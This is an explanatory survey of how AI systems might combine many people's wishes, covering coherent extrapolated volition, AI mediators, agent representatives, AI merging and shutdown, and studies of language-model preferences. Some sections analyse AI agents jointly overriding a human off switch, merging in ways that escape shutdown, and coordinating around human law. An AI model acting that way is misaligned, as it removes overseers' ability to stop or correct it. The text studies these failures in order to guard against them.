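It is clearer about what the AI should do when wishes diverge. The AI should leave those options open and wait for people to decide. If it finds too little agreement to act on, it should shut down "visibly and safely", because one possible answer is that humanity does not want anything in this sense. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference page that Yudkowsky and others edited, gives an example. Nearly everyone might agree that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the first and let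 people choose their own toppings.

Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting point, used mainly to find out what system people would want in its place. On the Arbital page he is more cautious, calling it far too difficult for a project's first attempt at machine intelligence. He recommends starting with an AI that performs limited tasks and treating CEV as a next step that rival parties could agree on in advance.

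### Three steps and their order

CEV involves three steps that researchers can study separately. *Learning* means finding out what people want now. *Idealising* means working out what they would want with more knowledge and reflection. *Combining* means turning the wishes of many people into one decision. An opinion poll followed by a majority decision involves learning and combining, but not idealising. A doctor who explains the risks of an operation before asking for consent helps the patient idealise a little, but doesn't need to combine wishes because there is only one patient.

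The order of the steps can change the result. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) discusses a three-judge court that must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant's behaviour breached it (q).

| | p: valid contract | q: breach | p and q: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
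| **Judge 1** | yes | no | no |
| **Judge 2** | no | yes | no |
| **Judge 3** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Majority** | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. This is the discursive dilemma.

Suppose an AI decides on the court's behalf and idealises the judges' views only by drawing logical conclusions from them. If it first works out where each judge's views lead and then combines the three verdicts, the defendant is not liable. If it first combines the judges' views on p and q and then reasons from the result, the defendant is liable. The judges and their beliefs are the same in both cases, and nobody has made a mistake.

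In another, starker example from List and Pettit, three workers are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. Each thinks the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. A majority accepts each premise, but every worker rejects a different one, so all three oppose the sacrifice. An AI that combined their views on each premise before reasoning to a conclusion would still impose the sacrifice on them.

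CEV mostly idealises before it combines, since it extrapolates individuals and then looks for agreement. But people are supposed to have "grown up farther together", so the AI must also model how they would influence each other, which already involves some combining. Anyone building a version of CEV would have to decide how to interleave the two steps, and the dilemma shows that this is more than a technical detail.

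List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can always produce a complete and logically consistent set of group judgments if it accepts every combination of consistent individual views and treats all members alike and all propositions alike. A group therefore has to give up at least one of these requirements. It can decide in advance which propositions to treat as premises, if its members can agree on that. It can also rely on its members' views becoming more alike. Majority voting gives consistent results if an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, on each proposition, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. Yudkowsky also hoped for convergence because he thought many disagreements come from factual errors and poor reasoning.

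A group can also leave some questions undecided. If it votes on k propositions and accepts only answers that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support, it will never contradict itself. The court votes on three propositions, so an answer would need support from more than two thirds of the judges. None of the answers in the table has that much support, so the court would decide nothing. CEV allows this indecision when it leaves options open. But a court has to reach a verdict, and a company that wants an AI to act for its shareholders will often need a decision too.

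### Objections and replies

Reflection may not lead a person to a single ideal self. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, argues that everyone has many possible ideal selves, who disagree about what to do, and that there is no further viewpoint from which to judge between them. Horne proposes that the actual person assess these selves' advice, but recognises that this seems to defeat the purpose of idealising. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, reaches a related conclusion: people cannot forever aim to approximate the self they would become and must actively create themselves, often in the here and now.

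The best reply is Yudkowsky's rule that the AI should act only where the possible results agree. This would probably let the AI protect humanity from extinction, and Yudkowsky suggested that CEV might provide only "emergency first aid" to civilisation. The rule helps much less when principals want guidance on questions that divide them, and the more ideal selves each person has, the less all those selves will agree on.

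CEV also depends on its initial definitions. Before an AI can extrapolate anything, someone has to define "knew more" and the other changes precisely enough for a machine to compute them. Yudkowsky conceded that different reasonable definitions might lead to different final systems, each best by its own standards. Asking wiser people to choose the definition doesn't help, because the programmers would first have to define wisdom.

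He replied that the first definition only has to be good enough for the AI to find and correct its faults, and that the programmers should not keep trying definitions until they like the answer. He would allow them about three attempts. Choosing among three results gives them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58). The Arbital page adds that if a project needed a dozen attempts, the first to pass inspection would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

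Even a single inspection creates a dilemma. The page gives the example of ancient Greeks who invent superintelligence. If they looked at the future their CEV would produce, the lack of glorious deaths in battle would horrify them and they might override it, but if they didn't look, a programming error could destroy them. One proposed compromise is a "Last Judge", a single person who sees the result and can answer only yes or no. These safeguards limit the programmers' power, but the outcome still depends on the definition they choose.

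Another objection concerns who is included. Yudkowsky would extrapolate every living human, including infants and people who have never heard of AI. On the Arbital page he defends this as a simple boundary around everyone now in the political process. People's idealised selves could still choose to give weight to animals or the dead, whereas programmers who included animals from the start might build in a mistake.

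A commenter on the page objected that others might propose weighting people by their current influence, or including everyone who has ever lived, and saw no natural default among these options. If the aim is to prevent a fight over AI, each party needs enough influence to have no reason to fight, but equal weights would sharply reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. Merging utility functions raises the same problem of choosing starting weights, and idealising people's wishes doesn't solve it.

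Including everyone also means including people who might wish others harm. In 2004 Yudkowsky accepted that if 80% of humanity remained selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the rest. The later page suggests that the idealised wishes of those who contributed to the project could veto the result. After a veto, the AI would try again without the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that, given unchecked power, would ignore everyone else's welfare.

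A small minority could be just as dangerous. The page had suggested combining people's wishes through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which delegates for different views bargain with one another. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a flaw in the original version, where anyone who rejects a deal falls back on a lottery that makes one random participant dictator. Suppose that 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If a good future is worth 1 and no future is worth 0, the lottery is worth this much to everyone else:

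(0.99 × 1) − (0.01 × 100) = −0.01

This is worse than getting nothing, so the other 99% would let the minority have all the world's resources in exchange for not creating the hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out such a lottery as the starting point. He wrote that anyone who might miss the problem, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. The episode supports careful theoretical work, because it exposed a disastrous design without harming anyone, but it is also a reason not to build a complete CEV soon.

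### AI mediators and proportional slates

In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants write their opinions on a contested question. One language model drafts group statements, and a second predicts how strongly each participant would endorse them. Participants criticise the chosen draft, and the system revises it. In a large UK study, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% did so, and that the system took account of dissenting views as well as the majority's.

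The Habermas Machine learns participants' present views and combines them, but leaves idealising to the participants, who may change their minds as they read and criticise the drafts. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine gives them no information about the issue and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. That common ground can also be shallow, since Tessler and colleagues define it in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) as what participants accept for the purposes of the conversation and need not deeply believe. A statement can therefore win wide endorsement without being what anyone would want after long reflection.

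A single statement can hide a lasting disagreement, which is one reason to produce several. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) combines language models with computational social choice, the study of algorithms that combine many people's preferences into one decision. Each participant describes their views in their own words. A language model uses these descriptions to predict how much each person would agree with any new statement, and to write statements designed to appeal to particular subgroups. A voting rule then selects a short list of statements that represents groups of participants in proportion to their size.

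Justified representation is one standard of proportionality. With 100 people and a slate of five statements, it requires that if 20 or more people all agree with some possible statement, at least one of them agrees with a statement on the slate. Because the model can write new statements, it may find positions that no participant had put into words.

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) turns the idea into a working system, PROSE, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. PROSE needs only a desired length for the slate and some text about each user. A model that writes poorly may miss a good statement, so PROSE generates many candidates and keeps the one with the most supporters. It learns and combines people's views, but again doesn't idealise them. A slate avoids the discursive dilemma because it can report contradictory views from different groups. But an agent that has to choose one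 course of action would still need a way to decide between those views.

An earlier exercise shows how far learning and combining can go with simple tools. Anthropic (2023) asked about 1,000 US adults to help choose rules for a chatbot, using the online voting platform Polis. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each. They broadly agreed on most statements, although Polis identified two distinct opinion groups. Anthropic turned the results into a constitution of 75 principles for training a model. These were the rules people favoured at the time, and Anthropic did not try to find out which they would keep after further thought.

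### AI representatives

With an AI mediator, people still have to read, write and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens if an AI agent deliberates on people's behalf. At the time of writing, the project's public website, also called Habermolt, had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

Each agent interviews its user and keeps a text file of what it learns. It then joins deliberations on a schedule, often without the user's knowledge. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the proposed group statements, and can propose another if it thinks an important position is missing. The Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the statements in pairs, picks the winner. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and the website then recalculates the result.

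The learning step was weak. The researchers scored how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, with 1 as the maximum. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words. Agents with longer files on their users did not write more distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's own views were replacing the users'. Only 33 of the opinions compared came from topic interviews, but the pattern is worrying for any scheme that relies on an AI to know what people think.

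The test of the combining step compared ten ways of producing a group statement across ten deliberations. Two language models acted as judges. For each agent, they decided whether a statement represented that agent's user better than a simple one-step summary did. They also rated from 1 to 5 how easily someone could act on the statement. The table gives the GPT judge's result first and the Claude judge's second.

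| Method | Beats the simple summary | Ease of acting on it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank the statements (Habermolt) | 62%, 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| One model writes a statement, told to be specific | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |
| One model writes 15 statements, agents rank them | 24%, 36% | 2.3, 1.8 |

Low and colleagues conclude that designers must trade off the two qualities, because a statement that suits everyone tends to be vague. The size of the trade-off is uncertain because the judges disagreed widely about the specific statement (26% against 87%). Both judges also worked from the agents' files on their users, so any errors in the learning step carried over into these scores.

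Habermolt does not idealise anyone's views, although a user might reconsider theirs after reading the winning statement. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the website revised an opinion. When someone did, nothing in the system showed whether the agent had misrepresented them or they had changed their mind. Misrepresentation is a failure of learning, while a change of mind may be the kind of reflection that idealising is meant to capture. The researchers suggest asking users which it was, an easy change that would start to produce data on how people's views develop. They leave open whether deliberation through agents can change people's preferences.

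### Predicting a person's considered view

Idealising would require an AI to predict what someone would think after reflection, and existing tests cover the easier task of predicting what they think now. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Jairo Gudiño and colleagues, in which language models predicted individuals' policy choices more accurately than those individuals' political orientation did. Under a 2025 definition by Daniel Jarrett and colleagues, which Low and colleagues summarise, an agent represents someone faithfully if the group reaches the same outcome as it would have with that person present. Jarrett and colleagues found that fine-tuned models can come close to meeting this standard. An agent could pass such a test while misstating its user's views, as long as the error didn't change the group's decision.

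Researchers could test idealising directly by recording people's views on an issue, giving them evidence and time to discuss it, and recording their views again. A model would see only the first set of views and try to predict the second. To be useful, it would have to predict better than assuming that nobody changes their mind. Citizens' assemblies, which bring together a representative sample of the public to study an issue, would suit this test well.

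An assembly gives people days or weeks to reflect, far less than the fifty years of growth in Yudkowsky's thought experiment, so the test could check only short-distance extrapolation. It would also reward a model for predicting every change of mind, including those caused by a misleading speaker or group pressure. To test idealisation, it would need a way to tell which changes people were right to make. Participants could at least say afterwards which changes they still endorsed.

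## Does the theory bear on design choices made today?

Nobody can yet build a complete merged utility function or fully carry out collective idealisation. The theory could still matter now if it showed that developers are making choices they will regret, for instance about how people can shut an AI down. Several researchers have argued that it does show this.

### Merging and shutdown

In 2019, Wei Dai returned to the subject of merging in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. The part about safety research has three premises:

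- AIs will be able to coordinate much more cheaply than people can, for example by merging.
- This ability will be an important part of what makes an AI competitive.
- An AI that lets people shut down or change it and its successors seemingly cannot merge with an AI that does not.

Some safety researchers look for methods that keep an AI competitive, because developers may skip a method that puts them behind their rivals. Dai concluded that such methods must also preserve the AI's ability to coordinate with other AIs, and was pessimistic about some proposals for this reason.

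Readers disputed whether coordination would be so easy. One objected that an AI's goals may be encoded in a neural network in a form that is hard to write down. Dai replied that the AIs would only need to isolate the parts of their networks that encode their goals, then optimise for a weighted average of the outputs, and that AIs unable to do this would lose out to those that could. That argument depends on AIs with separable goals being nearly as capable as the rest, which nobody has shown.

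Some parts of coordination may be harder for AIs than for people. The police can find a person who breaks an agreement, but a program may be able to copy itself anywhere. An AI that shows its code to a partner might also choose which code to show. And the parties still have to agree on how to divide the gains, as two companies do.

Dai considered enforcement a bigger obstacle than bargaining. In Dai's example, everyone knows that country A would have a 90% chance of conquering country B in a war that would cost each side $1 trillion. They could roll a ten-sided die instead and save the money. But if nothing holds A to the result, A will go to war whenever it loses the roll, and B's chance of being conquered rises to 99%. Two AIs that could bind themselves to the roll would avoid the war.

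The economist Robin Hanson found it implausible that AIs would be vastly better at coordination, and had pointed out that even agents with identical values can coordinate poorly. Dai's fallback argument was that designers will be able to explore many more kinds of mind than evolution did, that some of these will coordinate better than people, and that competition will favour them. This makes easy coordination likely eventually, but gives little basis for predicting when.

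The main test of the claim about competitiveness appeared under a sequel, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019). Dai argued that companies stop growing partly because their employees have different aims and hide information from one another. Copies of one AI would share values and could tell each other the truth, so a company run by them could grow far larger, to the point where, in the limit, one AI could run a whole economy.

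Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the trouble in the large companies he knew was that their plans were too complicated for anyone to understand easily. He came to agree that conflicting aims do more harm, but still doubted that competition would force countries to centralise. Antitrust law already stops some companies from merging, and countries don't disappear because they are inefficient. Dai answered that countries that refuse to centralise will fall behind and have little say in the long-term future. Shah accepted that military competition would create pressure to centralise. The premise therefore depends heavily on politics. A state that forbids its AIs to merge would be at a disadvantage, but might accept that if its rivals forbade it too.

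The incompatibility between shutdown and merging is better supported, because it follows almost directly from the definition of corrigibility. *Human Control* (2023) recounts that Soares and colleagues would let a corrigible agent create new agents only if those are corrigible too. Nayebi (2026) includes the same condition, called "corrigible progeny", in a formal list of requirements. When a corrigible AI merges with an incorrigible one, they create a new agent together. If the new agent ignores the shutdown button, the corrigible AI has violated its own design, but if it obeys the button, the incorrigible AI has handed its resources to something that other people can switch off.

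But this rules out only merging. A corrigible AI can still sign contracts, and its partners can allow for the risk that its overseers will intervene, as businesses do when they deal with a government that may lose the next election. Dai also had in mind AIs that are corrigible in different ways, such as two agents that answer to different companies. That conflict looks solvable, since the companies could agree that the merged agent will halt for either.

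The argument is not a good reason for developers to weaken shutdown provisions now. A company that gave up control of its AI to merge it with an uncontrollable one would lose what the provision was meant to protect. If Dai is right about competition, the better response is to keep uncontrollable AIs from gaining resources and make shutdown provisions compatible so that controllable AIs can merge with one another.

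### When corrigible agents interact

Shutdown provisions may limit how an AI cooperates, but interacting with other agents can also undermine those provisions. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) proved in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that agents may each defer to a human when alone but stop deferring when they act alongside one another.

They started from the off-switch game, a 2017 model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In the game, an agent is considering an action but doesn't know how much it is worth to a human. The agent can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait. If it waits, the human, who knows the action's true value, either allows the action or switches the agent off. Waiting is useful because the human can stop a harmful action. If the agent believes the human never makes mistakes, waiting is always at least as good as the alternatives.

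Real people do make mistakes. The model measures how error-prone the human is with a number β. When β is 1, the human approves an action worth 0.48 only about 62% of the time. Suppose the agent's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Agrawal and colleagues show that the agent prefers to wait exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

The agent therefore defers to the human if it is unsure enough about the action and trusts the human enough. With σ and β both equal to 1, it defers if it expects the action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. It acts without asking if it expects a higher value, and switches itself off if it expects a lower one.

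In their main example, a firm has two advertising campaigns, each controlled by one agent, and a marketing manager who can stop either. An agent that launches without asking overrides the manager's off switch. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget and earns 0.4 times what the first campaign would have earned alone plus 0.6 times what the second would have. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. The manager's β is 1.

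Each agent will wait if the other has switched off, because 0.48 is within the range. The next table gives the profit each agent expects when both have a choice, with agent 1's estimate first.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
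| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Suppose both agents plan to wait. Agent 1 can raise its estimate from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching, because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 also does better by launching (0.10) than by waiting (0.03). Agent 1 then still does better by launching (−0.10) than by waiting (−0.18). In the only equilibrium where neither agent randomises, both override the manager, although each would prefer that both wait.

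Both agents have the same goal, profit for the firm, and differ only in their beliefs. Giving every agent the right goal would therefore not prevent this failure.

Agrawal and colleagues also found a case in which deference does carry over from individuals to groups. If the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, then any number of agents that are corrigible alone are also corrigible together. The other agents' actions add the same amount to the value of each of an agent's options, so they don't change how those options compare.

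This result is fragile. Suppose an agent expects its action to be worth 0.4, and the two agents' actions together are worth 0.15 more than their sum. If the other agent acts, this agent's contribution is worth 0.55, which is above the limit of 0.5, so it stops waiting. An agent waits while another acts only if its *marginal* contribution, the difference its action makes given the other's, passes the single-agent test. For agent 1 in the advertising example, that contribution has a mean of 0.384, while the limit falls to 0.16 because the agent is less uncertain about that contribution. The researchers found similar failures under several other ways of combining values, and describe them as the norm.

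In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues used an example with two overseers. Two countries' AI systems detect a threat to the undersea cables that carry internet traffic. If both systems wait for human approval, the countries coordinate and get 6 each. If both act at once, their responses clash and the countries get 3 each. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both systems waiting is an equilibrium, and so is both acting, because each does best by matching what it expects the other to do. The countries might avoid the bad outcome by giving each other credible assurances that their systems will wait. Such assurances would not be enough in the advertising example.

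The published theorems cover a single overseer and agents that choose simultaneously, cannot communicate and have fixed beliefs. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), the only earlier work on the subject that the researchers knew of, covered narrower cases. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* shows that even with one agent, deference in a closely related model can disappear if the game lasts more than one round, the human is irrational or asking for feedback carries a utility penalty. Language models also may not decide whether to wait or act by calculating expected utilities.

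The result is still the most immediately useful piece of theory discussed here, because it identifies something developers can check and change. A company that tests whether each agent accepts shutdown when alone has not tested whether the agents will accept it as a group. Agrawal and colleagues suggest remedies that include rewarding agents for waiting and dividing work so that the agents' contributions add up independently. In the advertising example, a penalty of 0.1 for launching without approval would make waiting each agent's best choice whatever the other did. The penalty is only about a fifth of what each agent expects its own campaign to earn. A developer could also build the system so that no agent can launch a campaign without the manager's approval.

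Developers already face related choices in training. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) cites the result as one sign that a group of agents may lack the safety properties of its members. Anderson also warns that training agents to resist exploitation by other agents may make them more committed to their current goals and less corrigible, while training them to work together may encourage collusion.

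### Human law among AIs that can merge

Dai's 2019 post also challenged Hanson's view of how people could live safely alongside much more capable machines. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson argued that sharing a law that both people and machines accept matters more than whether machines have the right values. He compared future humans to someone choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need the inhabitants to respect their property. If AIs keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects people, humans could live comfortably on their savings.

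*Might law save us from uncaring AI* offers a reason why powerful AIs might go on enforcing a law that protects weak humans. It treats law as a commitment by a large majority to side with anyone others try to dominate. Someone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit a new majority in secret, and every approach to a possible recruit risks exposure and punishment. Members of the new majority would also have to worry that they might be the next victims. Neither deterrent depends on compassion, so both might work among AIs.

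Dai objects that AIs that merge their utility functions don't need law to keep the peace among themselves. To the extent that AIs can merge in this way, preserving legal institutions to protect humans would probably be futile. Easy coordination would also weaken both deterrents. AIs that can verify one another's commitments could form a new majority with less risk of betrayal, and once merged, they would have no separate members to fear being next. One reader compared humans to the peoples whom European empires colonised. Those empires often fought one another but still divided up Africa more or less peacefully, at the expense of the people living there.

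The objection is sound if AIs merge on a large scale, but it applies only to the period after they do. Hanson also discussed an earlier period in which machines are not vastly more capable than people and both sides gain from trade. Salib and Goldstein (2026), writing in the *Virginia Law Review*, use game theory to argue that current law is likely to trap people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other. They propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and bring lawsuits, as corporations can. This would give AIs something to lose from a conflict, at least while trade with people is worth more to them than what they could take by force.

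Developers can also build respect for law into agents, as *Law-Following AI* proposes. Such an agent obeys human law by design, without other AIs enforcing it, so Dai's objection is weaker here. The protection could still disappear if the agent merged into a successor that lacked this constraint, which is another reason to make successors inherit such constraints. A reader of Hanson's post noted that if developers can make machines value obedience to law, they could presumably give them other good values too. Law can therefore add to work on AI values but cannot replace it.

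Dai's argument counts against a long-term plan that relies on legal institutions alone, but it doesn't justify neglecting them today. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* also advises lawmakers to avoid placing people and AIs under separate legal systems. A clear dividing line would make it easier for AIs to agree on whom to exclude.

### Having methods ready before the public demands them

Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, gives a more political reason for early research. He expects the public and governments to make new demands of AI companies over the following 10 to 30 years, for example that AI be fair or not cause human extinction. He calls these *governance demands* to distinguish them from what customers will pay for. Legislators rarely require something that looks technically impossible, so a demand may fail because nobody has shown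 how to meet it.

Critch wants researchers to anticipate such demands, legitimise them and help to fulfil them. Anticipating means working out what people will ask for before they ask. Legitimising means publishing methods that show a demand is feasible, so that it can become a law or professional standard. Companies fulfil a demand when they put the methods into practice. The first company to do so makes it harder for its competitors to say it can't be done.

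Suppose the public wants everyone affected by a powerful AI to have a say in its rules, and the company that owns it says nobody knows how to arrange this. If a workable method is ten years of research away, the company can keep saying so for years. If the method is one year away, the excuse is weaker, and if the method already exists, the company has to explain why it won't use it. Critch insists that researchers must not exaggerate how complete their methods are, because that would make people distrust later claims of feasibility.

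He considered this the most important work a computer scientist could do for human survival, and singled out computational social choice as a way to meet a future need. He expected companies to sell AIs that serve individual users well, which would make society too fast and complicated for people to monitor. Algorithms would then have to monitor other algorithms and enforce principles on them, and someone would have to choose those principles.

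Christiano was not convinced that this called for new methods of social choice. In his reply to Critch, he expected firms and governments to use AI through their existing procedures. He thought the best response was to improve those institutions directly and to make AI better at tasks that help guide society, and he doubted that computer scientists were the best people for either job. Critch answered that giving everyone a more capable and loyal AI does not make society as a whole healthier, and may speed up a destructive outcome. He wanted AI systems whose benefits and fairness outsiders can see, so that people have less reason to fight over them.

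Daniel Filan, another commenter, objected that many governance demands are not worth meeting, because established companies may capture a regulator and use it to keep out competitors, and voters may support rules for activities they don't understand. He wanted researchers to help only with actually legitimate demands. Critch agreed with that conclusion but thought even flawed rules, such as Europe's data protection law, were useful because they establish that the public can restrict what companies do.

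Another reader, who had worked for a medical equipment company, questioned whether a lack of methods holds regulation back. Makers of medical devices must document their development and testing, and a regulator can keep a device off the market if the records are inadequate. Governments could require the same of AI companies without any new technology. This is a good objection to the claim that research must always come before regulation, but it doesn't apply to demands for which no procedure exists, such as giving millions of people a fair share of control over one system.

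For such demands, Critch's argument works best where researchers already have results to show. Anthropic's exercise with about 1,000 US adults and the PROSE system are early evidence that a company can gather and combine public views. Merging utility functions is much less developed, since there is no reliable way to get honest reports or settle the starting weights. Telling a legislator now that the method is ready would break Critch's own rule against exaggeration. His argument is a reason to work on those problems, but it doesn't show that they are more urgent than other demands, including safeguards against failures among present agents.

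### How widely to spread power

Coordination also affects the larger political choice of how many people should share control of the resources that advanced AI creates. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) concerns things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Each person may care too little to pay for them alone, even though everyone would be better off if all contributed.

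Forethought illustrates this with a world of 10 billion people and $100 trillion. People can buy basic goods (*x*), a private luxury that only the buyer values (*y*) and a shared good that everyone values (*g*). Each person's utility is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

| Who controls the money | Basic goods | Private luxuries | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
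| Everyone equally, without coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Everyone equally, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A person acting alone gets 0.025 from a dollar spent on private luxury and almost nothing from a dollar spent on the shared good. But if all 10 billion people agree to contribute a dollar each, the shared good receives $10 billion, which is worth 0.05 to each person, twice as much as the luxury. With these numbers, the deal is worthwhile only if more than 5 billion people take part.

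Forethought concludes that spreading power widely is valuable if large groups can coordinate. It had hoped that advanced AI would let them coordinate through voluntary contracts, but found the free-rider problem surprisingly hard to avoid. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs will fail if one person refuses. If only 90% need to sign, each person has a reason to let the others sign and pay.

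AI might even create new ways to free-ride. People who expect such a contract could alter their own minds to stop valuing the shared good. The designer would then leave them out, and others would pay for what they had originally wanted. If everyone did this, there would be no contract. The designer could commit to including everyone who had ever valued the good, but then each side would try to commit before the other. The problem resembles lying to a merged agent about one's beliefs, except that inspecting people's present values would not reveal that they had changed them.

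Forethought analyzes new forms of cooperation, but for now it prefers an existing mechanism, a government that can tax people and spend the money on shared goods they vote for. It also advises against dividing the future among millions of independent communities with no way to make them contribute.

The advice depends on what people will want. If they always spend a fixed share of their income on shared goods, whatever the price, neither coordination nor the distribution of power makes any difference. If people value additional private goods less and less, spreading power without coordination can reduce spending on shared goods, because a single ruler runs out of private wants sooner than billions of people do. For some utility functions, a ruler would spend more on shared goods than even a well-coordinated population. Forethought acknowledges this uncertainty and the possibility that a majority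 might coordinate to fund something worthless or cruel. The model is too speculative to settle how governments should distribute control of AI now, but it is a reason not to give up the power to tax because AI-written contracts are expected to replace it.

### Decisions that developers face now

Many agents already have more than one principal. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists four, whose wishes may conflict: the developer, the organisation that deploys the agent, the operator and the user. It points out that deciding whose interests come first is partly a question of governance, which no technique can answer alone. Critch and Russell's shifting weights don't settle that question either.

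When two companies jointly own an agent, it helps to separate the power to halt it from the power to change its objectives. If either company can halt the agent, neither has to rely on the other in an emergency. But a company that could also change the objectives alone could take back what it had conceded in the original bargain. A company might still threaten to halt the agent to force a renegotiation, so the companies should also agree in advance on who can restart it and on what terms.

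| Design decision | What the theory adds | Does it change the choice today? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people can shut an agent down | Dai: a shutdown provision may prevent mergers with uncontrollable AIs | No. Developers should keep the provision. |
| How to test shutdown when several agents work together | Agrawal and colleagues: agents that defer alone may not defer in a group | Yes. Developers should test the whole group, and block or penalise unapproved actions. |
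| Which constraints new sub-agents inherit | Nayebi: a corrigible agent may create only agents that also respect shutdown | Yes. Shutdown should reach every sub-agent. |
| Whose instructions prevail when principals disagree | Critch and Russell: an efficient agent's weights follow the evidence, but the principals must choose where they start | Hardly. Developers still need to set an explicit order of precedence. |
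| Who may amend a shared agent's objectives | One principal's correction may breach its bargain with another | Yes, for jointly owned agents. Any owner should be able to halt the agent, but all should have to approve a change to its objectives. |

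## Is it too early to do this work?

So far the theory has changed only a few of the decisions developers face, and a critic might say researchers started too soon. The critic could mean that present AI models have nothing to merge, that nobody can test the theory without systems to try it on, or that AI will soon do the work better than people can. Any of these could be true even if the others are false.

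### Whether present models have anything to merge

Dai's original proposal works best for AIs with an explicit objective, but developers do not write one into a language model. They train a neural network on text and then on feedback about its answers, so any aims it has are hard to read, as one of Dai's readers had pointed out. In 2023 Dai discussed the objection that merging such systems is hardly more realistic than merging human utility functions.

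Dai replied that an AI that repeatedly improves itself will probably end up with a utility function, or another stable and explicit statement of its values, because this makes it harder to manipulate, stops its values from drifting and helps it coordinate. Dai added that AIs without utility functions could still negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise between their own. The nearest human equivalent may be having and raising children together, which Dai expected to be much harder and take more resources. Dai thought that AIs with simple aims, such as making paperclips, would have an advantage in both respects, and considered this bad news.

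The first reply is a forecast that nobody can check yet. The second requires only that each AI has preferences stable enough to negotiate over, and researchers have looked for such preferences in current models.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which they would prefer. They presented pairs in both orders and repeated the questions, because a model does not always give the same answer. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, in the form of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The predicted probability that a model chooses x over y is

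P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the means are 1 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 73% of the time. When the fitted numbers also predict choices that the researchers left out of the fitting, the preferences are coherent in the sense that one ranking explains them.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly sampled triples formed a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). On open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, these models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the values were ones no developer would choose. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones.

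Later studies have tested these conclusions more rigorously. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices proves little. They took 100 of the outcomes and had a language model write weaker and stronger versions, seven in all for each outcome, changing only the feature that makes it better or worse. They then compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. The table shows how often three sizes of GPT-5.4 met this standard across all seven versions, with and without time to reason before answering.

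| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

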